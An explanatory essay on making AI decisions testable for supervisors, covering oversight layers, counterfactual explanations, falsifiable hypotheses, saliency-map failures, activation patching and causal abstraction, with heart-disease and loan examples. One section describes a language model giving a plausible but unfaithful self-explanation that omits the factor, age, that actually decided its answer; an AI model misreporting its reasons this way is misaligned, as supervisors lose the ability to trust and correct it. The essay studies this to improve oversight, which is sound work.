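# Explanations of AI decisions that supervisors can test: counterfactual and falsifiable explanations

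## What supervisors need to know about an AI decision

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI have tried many forms, including scores for how much each input mattered, simplified copies of a complicated system, and, more recently, a language model's written explanation of its own answer. Some explanations can be checked against the system itself. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the case that would have altered the decision. A falsifiable explanation implies predictions about the system that a feasible test could show to be wrong. "The answer would have been no if the patient had been under 50" is both, because it names such a change and a person with access to the system can test it by entering a lower age.

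Much software needs no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting mail by postal code. In such cases, either mistakes do little harm or engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust the output. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can write down everything the system has to get right. No one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to put into code. A supervisor then has to judge the system's behaviour case by case. A supervisor is someone responsible for overseeing an AI system, with authority to approve, correct, escalate or stop what it does, and the term includes a regulator's staff.

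### Two patients who differ only in age

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a language model that judges whether patients have heart disease and gives different answers for two patients whose profiles differ only in age. One of the short profiles in the paper's experiments describes a man between 40 and 50 whose chest pain is not typical of angina (pain from poor blood supply to the heart). He has a flat ST segment (part of the heart's electrical trace) and normal blood sugar, resting ECG, cholesterol and blood pressure. Suppose the model answers that this man has no heart disease, but answers that he does when someone changes only his age, to between 60 and 70.

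The heart-disease model is the target model here, the one whose decisions people want to explain and predict. The older version of the man is a counterfactual, a version of the case that differs from the real one in stated ways and is used to ask what the target model would have done. If the model gives the same two answers when someone repeats the questions, they show that changing this man's age, with all his other readings as they are, is enough to turn a no into a yes. The answers reveal nothing about the man's heart. The switch isn't necessarily a mistake, because the risk of heart disease does rise with age.

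### Who asks what

Whether that fact matters, and what else a supervisor needs to know, depends on the supervisor's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening in it to reduce risk, and judges oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar, which *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises. It separates at least three layers.

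Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks for faults that show up over many cases, such as drift, a shift in a model's performance over time. Its remedies include retraining and redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. The layers describe roles, so a radiologist who overrides an output and also reports a suspicious pattern to the developers is doing real-time oversight and contributing to systemic oversight.

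Applied to the two patients, the layers lead to different questions.

| Supervisor's task | "What would happen if" question | What would answer it | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one decision as it is made (real-time) | Would the answer for this man change if only his age were different? | His own profile, run again at other ages | Approve, override, order another examination |
| Find a repeated fault (systemic) | If age alone changed, how many patients would get a different answer, and which ones? | The same change across many profiles, set against confirmed diagnoses | Retrain the model, or limit its use to certain patients |
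| Check compliance | Would two patients alike in all but age get different answers, and do the rules allow that? | Matched pairs, plus the rule that applies | Demand a correction, suspend use |

Even a perfect explanation of one decision does not show how the model treats other patients. The model might change its decision at age 55 for this man and at 70 for a woman with different symptoms, or age might hardly matter for anyone else. Conversely, a clinician cannot tell from an accurate summary over thousands of patients what decided the case in front of her. Doshi-Velez and Kim drew a similar distinction between local explanations of a single decision and global explanations, which describe general patterns and suit the search for bias. They also expected time to matter, since a clinician at the bedside has minutes and an analyst may have days. They offered both points as hypotheses.

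A hiring case from Gaube and colleagues shows why the layers depend on each other. An AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound leads to bad transcripts, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and bad transcripts can lower scores. A hiring manager can see the transcription error rate for one applicant and disregard the score. But a technician is needed to compare ratings across groups and see that the same group of applicants keeps losing out, and a compliance officer is needed to decide whether this is unfair treatment. All of them would benefit from knowing what the score would have been with a clean recording.

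Supervisors can rarely redo the work themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI grader of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning the grader's strengths and weaknesses and looking for points it had awarded unjustly. Insight into how the AI reaches its decisions was one of four needs that emerged from the discussions. The workshops are evidence of what a small number of experts want, but they did not establish that such insight makes anyone a better supervisor.

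### Knowledge is one condition out of four

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She has causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation and of the effects of her options. She has self-control, so she can decide on an action and carry it through. She has fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk.

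The clinician supervising the heart-disease model needs to be able to overrule its answer, know that the answer depends on age and that a further examination could settle the matter, be alert enough to act, and care more about the patient than about clearing the queue.

Sterz and colleagues list explanations among the aids to epistemic access, along with what-if analyses such as the questions in the table above. An explanation can't fix a broken stop button or help a supervisor whose mind wanders because her job is dull. Their standard for knowledge is fairly modest, though, since a supervisor needs to know only enough to reduce the risk. An explanation of the heart-disease model can therefore leave out most of the model's workings if it includes what bears on her choice.

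They deliberately let the context determine how much knowledge is enough. Their argument is also conceptual, and they do not measure whether explanations provide that knowledge. Gaube and colleagues review the empirical work and warn that explainability does not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

### Good medicine, wrong account of the model

Language models can produce explanations easily. A self-explanation is a model's account of its own decision. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Because it comes first, it can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that influenced the answer.

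Suppose the model's self-explanation for the younger man's "no" is that his pain is not typical of angina and his blood pressure, cholesterol and resting ECG are normal. A cardiologist could accept all of this, but it is equally true of the older version of the man, for whom the model answered "yes". The explanation omits age, which is what changed the answer.

The explanation might still be partly right. Perhaps the normal readings did count, but age was decisive. To test this, someone can raise the younger man's cholesterol and blood pressure in the profile and make his ECG abnormal, separately and together, and run the model again each time. If the answer is always no, the readings played no part in keeping it at no, and the explanation is medically sound but contains nothing true about how the model decided.

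Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually determined the decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. The paragraph about cholesterol is plausible but unfaithful. "He is under 50" would be faithful, but a cardiologist might well consider it a poor reason. A supervisor who grades explanations by their medical quality will therefore prefer the unfaithful one here. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on how researchers evaluate explanations, mainly argues that they should stop treating such criteria as the same.

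Nobody can look up what determined a language model's answer, so the faithfulness of an explanation has to be tested indirectly. Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict what the model does on related cases, as a faithful explanation should. This is a reasonable test, but an unfaithful explanation can also pass it. Being told that the model answers yes for most men over 60 would help an observer predict its answers, even if the model never used age and relied on something correlated with it.

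*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that a computer program might extract accurate predictions from an explanation that no person can use. The paper therefore focuses on simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, because people have to form a mental picture of the model from what they read.

### Predicting the model, verifying the decision, feeling that one understands

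Suppose a clinician has learned that the model diagnoses heart disease in men like her patient from about age 55. She can now predict the model's answers fairly well, but she still doesn't know whether her patient has the disease. To find out, she needs evidence about him, such as a scan or a colleague's opinion. A scan can verify the model's answer for him, but it won't show her what the model will do with the next patient.

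Prediction does help with verification, but indirectly. Once the clinician knows that the answer depends on age, she can ask whether age deserves that much weight in a man with his readings. If she thinks not, she has a reason to order the scan. She can use her knowledge of the model to decide what to check, but she has to check it independently of the model. Sterz and colleagues add that people who have already seen a system's output selectively notice information that agrees with it. A clinician who forms her own view of the patient first may be better able to judge the model's answer.

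A supervisor's report that an explanation is clear is weak evidence that they could foresee the model's next mistake. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes user tests, with more than 2,100 responses, in which people tried to predict a model's output after a change to the input. Their ratings of an explanation's quality did not appear to predict how much it helped them.

The same explanation can also suit one supervisory task and fail another. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared types of explanation in simulations. The explanations that matched the model most closely worked best for detecting that it used a forbidden feature, which resembles the compliance officer's problem with age. Robust explanations, which stay stable across similar inputs, worked best for predicting what happens after a change. Under time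 pressure, sparse explanations, which mention few features, worked best for predicting the model's output. The tasks were simulated and only loosely match hospital roles, but the results count against looking for one best explanation for every supervisor. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already called the motives for wanting interpretable models "diverse and occasionally discordant".

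### Where the prediction test came from

Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced the standard terms for testing explanations by prediction. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". A person who correctly predicts that the heart-disease model will miss a sick patient therefore succeeds, even though the model's diagnosis is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, a person receives the explanation, the input and the output, and must identify what has to change for the model to give a desired output. For the younger man, a correct answer would be his age.

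Later researchers mostly reversed this second task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the experimenter changes the input and the participant predicts the new output. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* extended this version to the free-prose explanations that language models produce. Doshi-Velez and Kim classed such simulation tasks as simplified stand-ins, useful because researchers can run them cheaply with lay people. They thought the best way to show that a system works was to test it with experts doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.

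Many recent experiments use other language models instead of people to make the predictions, and their results conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations improved predictions on short structured cases like the heart-disease profiles. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no improvement for explanations of open-ended behaviour, and explanations from specially trained models misled the stronger predictors.

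## When an explanation is a claim that a test can refute

If an explanation fits everything a model might do, nobody can use it to predict what the model will do. "Age mattered" fits almost everything. It holds if the heart-disease model changes its answer for an older patient, but even if the answer stays the same, age may still have mattered a little, alongside the other readings.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought this kind of safety was a defect. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he argued that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. His argument rests on an asymmetry: no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he complained that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain equally well a man who pushes a child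 into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's followers saw this as a strength of the theory.

Boge and Mosig (2025) make a similar demand of explanations drawn from AI models in *Put it to the Test*. A hypothesis is testable if there are definable conditions under which people would reject it, and if it is precise enough for someone to state them. They also warn that Popper's criterion has known problems, including that the point at which evidence amounts to a refutation is arbitrary. A prediction can also fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. If the answer for the older man is no, the claim about age may be false, or the developer may have updated the model overnight. Testers therefore need to record the model version, the exact wording and the settings.

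A claim can be falsifiable without explaining anything. "The model answers yes to 40% of the profiles in this file" is easy to refute, but it doesn't explain any of those answers. According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions by showing how the outcome would change under interventions on the factors it names. An intervention here means changing one factor in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor.

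Boge and Mosig illustrate this with the history of scurvy. The British navy introduced a daily lemon ration in 1797, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. "Lemons cure scurvy" was often true, but people could not use it to predict what boiling the juice would do. The explanation in terms of vitamin C, which chemists identified in 1933, made that prediction possible.

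Interventions are much easier on a model than on a sailor, because the tester only has to edit the patient's profile.

### Pictures that feel like explanations

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that much research on neural networks has produced explanations that nobody could refute. Researchers build intuitions from striking pictures and individual examples, and too rarely turn them into hypotheses that could fail. Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers can still use intuition but should check it. The paper's opening example is the bell curve. In one dimension, most of the probability lies near the centre. People expect the same in a thousand dimensions, but there nearly all of it lies in a thin shell far from the centre.

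Leavitt and Morcos's main case is saliency maps, which colour the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output. If the map for a photo of a cat highlights the ears, the viewer concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. Many methods produced nearly identical maps after the researchers reset all the network's parameters or trained it on shuffled labels. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. People find outlines meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected anything the network had learned.

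Saliency methods did badly on other checks too. If two inputs differ in one feature and the network treats them differently, a saliency method should mark that feature as important. Our two patients differ only in age and the network treats them differently, so a method that gave age no weight would fail. Many methods failed this requirement or its converse, that a feature the network ignores should get no weight. In a task where a network answered questions about images, people who saw saliency maps predicted the network's behavior no better than people who didn't. A later study found a weak benefit.

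Their other case concerns single neurons. Researchers had found neurons that responded to cat faces, or to whether a text was positive or negative. The claim that a network relies on such a neuron for that task can be tested by ablation, which means switching the neuron off and seeing what the network can no longer do. When researchers ablated the well-known "sentiment neuron", the network could still label sentiment almost as well. The wider evidence was mixed. In one language study, removing neurons that responded to specific linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

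Ablation also can't show whether a network needs to develop such neurons in the first place, because the network learned its task with the neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks under a penalty that discouraged neurons from specialising in particular classes of image. The networks mostly did without this specialisation, and some performed better.

They advise researchers to state hypotheses that could fail, to be more skeptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, to quantify results, and to run experiments with people if the method is meant for people. They show how to improve a hypothesis by rewriting one in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions is untestable, because nobody can say what it would mean for them not to be the foundation. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak,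 since such neurons might exist without doing anything. A better version predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. The strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network stores curves in patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing the pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

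*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) finds similar weaknesses in newer research on the internal workings of models. The remedies it takes from cognitive neuroscience include stating assumptions openly, so that others can examine and test them, and explaining a system at several levels, from what it does and why down to the parts that carry it out. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would very probably fail it. Running the older man's profile once is not a severe test, because a model that answered at random would pass half the time.

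### From "age mattered" to a claim that can fail

Suppose a developer says that age mattered to the heart-disease model's answer. A supervisor can ask for five additions.

1. **The change.** Someone replaces "between 40 and 50" with "between 60 and 70" in the profile and leaves every other word alone.
2. **The predicted behaviour.** The model will answer yes more often. "The answer will be different" would be weaker, since movement in either direction would satisfy it.
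3. **The size of the effect.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same profile can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. The claim therefore has to be about a rate: the share of yes answers will rise by at least 50 percentage points.
4. **The range of cases.** The claim covers men whose chest pain is not typical of angina and whose blood sugar, resting ECG, cholesterol and blood pressure are normal, whatever the shape of their ST segment. It makes no prediction about women or about men with high cholesterol.
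5. **The refuting result.** The tester runs both versions of a profile many times. If the 95% confidence interval for the rise lies entirely below 50 points, the claim is false for that profile, and so it is false for the range as stated.

In symbols, the claim for each set of readings is

P(yes | aged 60–70, same readings) − P(yes | aged 40–50, same readings) ≥ 0.5

Some invented results show how the rule works.

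| Yes at 40–50 | Yes at 60–70 | Rise in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 83 (75 to 91) | Claim survives |
| 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 25 (12 to 38) | Refuted |
| 10 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 45 (34 to 56) | Undecided |
| 100 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | 45 (41 to 49) | Refuted |

In three of the four rows age clearly changed the rate and the claim still didn't survive. "Age mattered" would have passed every time.

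Strictly speaking, no number of runs can contradict a claim about a rate, because a very unlikely streak is always possible. The tester has to decide how unlikely a streak must be to count against the claim, and this decision involves the arbitrariness that Boge and Mosig mention. The 50 points are also a choice, and a sensible choice depends on what the supervisor would do with the answer. Neither choice is a serious problem if the tester makes it before seeing the results. However many times she runs one patient's profile, she learns only about that profile, so she has to try several profiles from the stated range.

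The two patients who suggested the claim can't count as evidence for it. Boge and Mosig make this point about a network that predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic fault that affects how well a tumour responds to immune therapy. Its heatmaps highlighted mucus-rich tissue, as expected from the known biology of these tumours. But researchers had used that same biology to interpret the heatmaps, so the agreement didn't test the explanation.

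The test also needs a baseline edit that changes the wording but no fact about the patient, such as rewriting "between 40 and 50" as "in his forties". If that edit alone moves the rate by 40 points, the model is sensitive to wording, and part of the rise that seemed to come from age may come from the rewording.

The most informative tests separate the claim from a rival. Perhaps the model takes age into account only when the ST segment is flat. The man in our example has a flat ST segment, so this explains the original switch just as well. Boge and Mosig adopt a formula from the philosophers Schupbach and Sprenger for how well a hypothesis H explains a result E, given what the tester already knows:

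power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] ÷ [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

Explanatory power runs from −1, where H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, where H perfectly explains E. Suppose the tester starts with even odds between the two hypotheses and makes the same change of age for men whose ST segment slopes upwards. She expects a large rise with probability 0.9 if the developer's claim is true and 0.1 if the rival is. A large rise would then increase the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and no large rise would reduce it to 0.1. The claim's power to explain a large rise is 0.8, and the rival's is −0.8. If she had instead repeated the original test on men with flat ST segments, both figures would have been zero, however many times she ran it.

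### A tumour map checked with a stain

A heatmap can be the start of a testable explanation if someone derives a prediction from it. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, with a network that detects bowel cancer in tissue samples. They used 100 samples with tumours and 100 without, taken from 190 patients. An infrared microscope recorded 427 values for each pixel, compared with three in an ordinary colour photo. The training labels showed only whether each small piece of an image came from a tumour region or a cancer-free sample, not where in the piece the tumour lay.

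This network first produces an activation map, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and then computes its yes-or-no answer from the map alone. Schuhmacher and colleagues write the general case as f(x) = (y, h), where x is the image, y the answer and h the map or another output that people can interpret. They define a falsifiable explanation as a hypothesis that connects h with the physical sample the image came from. Here the hypothesis was that high activation marks tumour and the tissue associated with it.

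The reference to the sample is important because looking at the image again would settle little, and nobody can read an infrared image with 427 channels by eye anyway. Infrared imaging leaves the tissue unaltered. The researchers could therefore stain three of the same sections with haematoxylin and eosin, the dyes pathologists normally use to make tumours visible. A pathologist marked the tumour-associated areas, and the researchers compared them with the map by a Dice score:

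Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (active area + marked area)

A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. All three sections scored above 0.5, which Schuhmacher and colleagues call good agreement. But they also report that the active area always lay inside the marked area, in which case a score of 0.5 means the map covered only a third of what the pathologist had marked. They suggest that part of the gap comes from the difficulty of marking poor-quality images. The pathologist's markings also included supporting tissue that may contain no tumour cells.

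So the staining supports the claim that active regions are tumour-related much better than the claim that tumour-related regions are active, which is the one a supervisor worried about missed cancers needs. The researchers also used only three sections and named no score that would have refuted their hypothesis. Still, the experiment could have gone against them. Boge and Mosig, one of whom also worked on the tumour study, point out that the network might have been responding to bright pixels rather than to cancer, and the stain offers evidence on this that the original image could not.

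The two-step design also removes doubt about whether the highlighted region affected the answer. With many other networks, that region may lie on a tumour and still have little to do with the answer. Kaczmarzyk's *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* reports that attention maps, widely used to interpret pathology models, often highlight regions that do not directly influence the prediction. It also found that models for detecting breast cancer metastases may overlook small tumours and that non-tumour tissue can mislead them.

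Some explanations can be tested without a laboratory. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) built a prototype slide viewer in which a user can check an explanation's claims by running the classifier on one small window of the slide at a time. They also used general-purpose vision-language models to measure how predictive each explanation was, and report that this could tell competing explanations apart.

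### Testing a claim about the inside of a model

A developer may want to claim more than a link between input and output, for example that the heart-disease model works out whether the patient is over 55 and then combines this with his readings. A neural network computes its answer in layers, and the intermediate numbers are called its activations. The developer would be claiming that a particular group of activations represents whether the patient is over 55.

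Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run into another. The tester runs the older man's profile and saves the group of activations claimed to encode age. She then runs the younger man's profile, replaces the same activations with the saved ones, and runs the remaining layers. If the claim is correct, the model should now treat the younger man as if he were over 55 and answer yes.

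Even with that result, the group might also carry other information. To check, she takes the group's activations from a 45-year-old patient with high cholesterol and typical angina, for whom the model answers yes, and moves them into the younger man's run. Both men are under 55, so the proposed mechanism predicts that the answer will stay no. If it changes to yes, the activations also carry information about cholesterol or angina, and the claim is wrong.

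Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts turned this kind of comparison into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes the proposed mechanism as a small program with named variables, such as "over 55", and matches each variable to a set of activations in the network. She then makes the same swap in both. In the network she replaces the activations with those from another input, and in the program she replaces the variable with its value for that input. This is an interchange intervention. If the program describes the network correctly at this level of detail, the two should give the same answer after every swap, and the program is then a causal abstraction of the network. The usual score is

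interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with matching answers ÷ all swaps

A wrong explanation can still get a high score. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 swaps and the program predicts a changed answer in only 200 of them. If she has picked activations that play no part in the decision, the swaps never change the network's answer. The network still matches the program in the other 800 cases, so she scores 80% with a mechanism that is entirely wrong. It is safer to report a separate score for the swaps that should change the answer.

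### What a passed test leaves open

Even a high score obtained honestly may show only where something happens. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies find a component with a causal effect on behaviour without describing what the component does. They cite research on how language models recall facts. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a model, but a later study found that this did not mean those layers were the ones to edit to change a fact.

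More than one mechanism can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that aligned with the same network.

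Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the function matching the program's variables to activations may be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers use a simple linear function, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. A score therefore means little unless the researcher limits how complicated the matching may be. An untrained network makes a good control, for the same reason that resetting the parameters was a good check on saliency maps.

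In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree with Leavitt and Morcos about falsifiability and think that causal methods come closer to it than heatmaps do. But they find three faults in the features that researchers currently identify inside models. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours. The same change doesn't reliably have the same effect on similar inputs. And several features may seem to control one behaviour, with no principled way to say which is the real cause. They argue that a falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success and failure.

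Lee and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people then describe in words. Researchers used text formatted as chat to find a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to carry over to ordinary web text. In a second, invented example, all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men, and all the men are doctors. That data can't show whether a neuron responds to "doctor" or to "male", although only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. To find out, someone has to test the neuron on a man who isn't a doctor. Lee and colleagues also rate four common families of methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power, and none earns a clear yes on all three. These ratings are judgements made in a position paper, not measurements. The paper also reports successes,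 including a model whose readings of knee X-rays improved considerably after experts corrected the medical concepts on which it based its predictions.

The objection is strong against claims about a model's internals but much weaker against the claim about age. The age field in a profile is a stable unit that anyone can find and change, and the five additions include a criterion of failure. Inconsistency across inputs is still a danger, and the only protection is to state the range of cases and sample from it. However, these tests don't show the supervisor how the model works. Two models can give identical answers on every profile she tries and still work differently, so they may give different answers for a patient unlike any she has tested.

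Defenders of post-hoc explanation, which interprets a trained model without claiming to reveal its inner workings, think she can accept this. Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations can yield real knowledge if people acknowledge the approximation and test the explanations rigorously. Boge and Mosig, who hold a compatible view, compare the outputs of explanation methods to a model ship, which can have the right proportions but the wrong materials and still help people find out how the real ship will behave in a canal.

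One such approximation might be the rule "For men with normal readings, the model answers yes from about age 55." If it correctly predicts 95% of the model's answers on new profiles, a clinician could reasonably use it for those men. But its errors may not be random. If they mostly involve patients with rare combinations of symptoms, the rule will fail in the cases where she most needs to know what the model will do.

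## Explanations that name a change which would alter the decision

A clinician needs many test runs before she can rely on a rule about when the heart-disease model answers yes. A counterfactual explanation is much narrower, since it covers one case and one change to it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, when lawyers disagreed about whether European data protection law gave those people a right to an explanation. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earns £30,000, and that it would have offered him one if he earned £45,000. Without understanding the lender's software, he can use this to look for mistakes in his records, contest the decision or plan his next application.

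A full explanation of this kind has three parts: the values some variables had, other values that would have produced a different score, and the condition that all remaining variables stay the same. This condition is easy to forget, and it causes most of the problems described below.

### Searching for the nearest case with a different answer

Many changes would reverse a refusal. An income of ten million would probably do it, but the applicant learns almost nothing from that. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for a small change that is enough. Starting from the real case x, they search for a counterfactual x′ by solving

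min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered case and y′ is the desired score, so the squared difference measures how far the altered case still misses the target. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far it has moved from the real case. The weight λ sets how much a miss counts relative to a change to the case. Because λ can grow without limit, any miss eventually outweighs any change, and only cases that hit the target remain. In practice the researchers solve for x′, raise λ and solve again until the result is close enough. This search reverses the usual training process by adjusting the data while holding the model's weights fixed, so the same software can usually do both.

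A small example shows what λ does. A lender approves a loan if 2I − 3M is at least 4, where I is income in tens of thousands and M is the number of missed payments. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 3, so the lender refuses him. Suppose the search may change only his income and measures distance as the change in I. It then minimises λ(2I − 7)² + |I − 3|, and for any λ of at least 0.25 the solution is I = 3.5 − 1/(8λ).

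| λ | Income found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 1 | 33,750 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 34,875 | 3.975 |
| 100 | 34,987.50 | 3.9975 |

The answer approaches 35,000, the lowest income the lender would approve. If the search stops at λ = 10, it gives 34,875, which is close but makes the explanation false, because the lender would refuse that income too. Someone has to run the altered case through the model before presenting it as an explanation.

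How distance between cases is measured matters more than the search method. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier GPA and entrance exam score (LSAT). For each student, they searched for the nearest case with an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the search changed race, coded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1, it changed one student's GPA from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. GPAs span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd GPA counted as close.

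To fix this, they divided each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature normally varies, and added up the results. The new explanations left every GPA unchanged. One student's explanation changed the LSAT score from 48 to 32.4, and another's changed the score from 28 to 33.5 and the student's race to white.

Researchers have since treated three properties that appear in this paper as separate requirements. Sparsity means changing few features, so that people can take in the explanation. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes encourages sparsity, whereas squared distances tend to spread the change over all the features. Plausibility means that the altered case could exist, which closeness to the original doesn't guarantee. Changes too faint for people to see can switch an image classifier's label, apparently because the altered picture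 falls just outside the range of real images. Diversity means offering several different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues find them by starting the search from different random points, and they think a varied set is often more helpful than the single nearest case, which may involve changing something the person can't change.

Sparsity and plausibility can conflict. A counterfactual that changes only a patient's age, from 70 to 30, is as sparse as possible, but there may be no 30-year-old with the patient's other readings.

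### Two true explanations for one refusal

The refused applicant has two short explanations available. With an income of 35,000 he would have scored 4, and with no missed payments he would have scored 6. Both are true. (Read literally, the formula treats 6 as a miss, because the target is exactly 4. For a yes-or-no decision, any score of at least 4 should count as a hit.)

Which change the applicant is told about may depend on the other people in the lender's data, even when the lender's rule is the same. If the median absolute deviation is 10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, the extra 5,000 of income is a distance of 0.5 and one fewer missed payment is a distance of 1, so he is told about income. If the deviation for income is only 4,000, the extra income is a distance of 1.25 and he is told about the missed payment. If more than half of all applicants have missed no payments, the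 deviation for missed payments is zero and the formula divides by zero.

Suppose a supervisor at the lender hears only that an income of 35,000 would have been enough. The next file shows an income of 35,000 and two missed payments. She expects approval, but this applicant scores 1 and the lender refuses him. The explanation was true for an applicant with one missed payment, but she applied it to an applicant with two. She could make the same mistake if she heard only that having no missed payments would have been enough, because an applicant with no missed payments and an income of 15,000 scores only 3.

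She could not work out the rule even from both explanations together. A different rule, "approve anyone who earns at least 35,000 or has missed no payments", also fits the original refusal and both counterfactuals, but it would approve the two applicants whom the lender turns down. A true counterfactual establishes the model's decision in only one case, and a supervisor needs to know the range of cases over which it holds.

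| Missed payments | Lowest income approved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 65,000 |

An explanation that included it might read: "35,000 is enough with one missed payment, and each further missed payment adds 15,000." She can test that on applicants with two or three missed payments, and a single wrong prediction would refute it.

A counterfactual is more informative if it is minimal, meaning that no smaller change would alter the decision. If 35,000 is the lowest sufficient income, the supervisor also knows that 34,000 would not have been enough. "He would have been approved at 100,000" is equally true, but she couldn't use it to predict the decision at incomes between 30,000 and 100,000. Even the minimal counterfactual doesn't help her predict the decision for an applicant with two missed payments.

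If the nearest counterfactual changes a student's race, a compliance officer can conclude that the model's treatment of that student depends on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Their own search changed race for Black students but never for white students, although the same network scored both groups. Likewise, the counterfactual "an income of 35,000" doesn't mention missed payments, which matter a great deal. A developer could therefore provide many true counterfactuals about cholesterol without showing that the heart-disease model ignores age. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is probably better than explanations of single decisions at uncovering systematic bias.

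### The model's answer and the patient's heart

Suppose the heart-disease model predicts disease for a man with typical angina, but would predict no disease if his record listed another kind of chest pain. A painkiller might change the symptoms he reports, and therefore the prediction, without changing his arteries. The counterfactual explanation is true of the model, but using it as medical advice could harm him.

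This happens because a model trained to predict an outcome can use anything correlated with it, including the outcome's effects. Chest pain helps to predict heart disease because heart disease causes it. A model can predict well without distinguishing causes from effects, but someone deciding what to change needs to know which is which.

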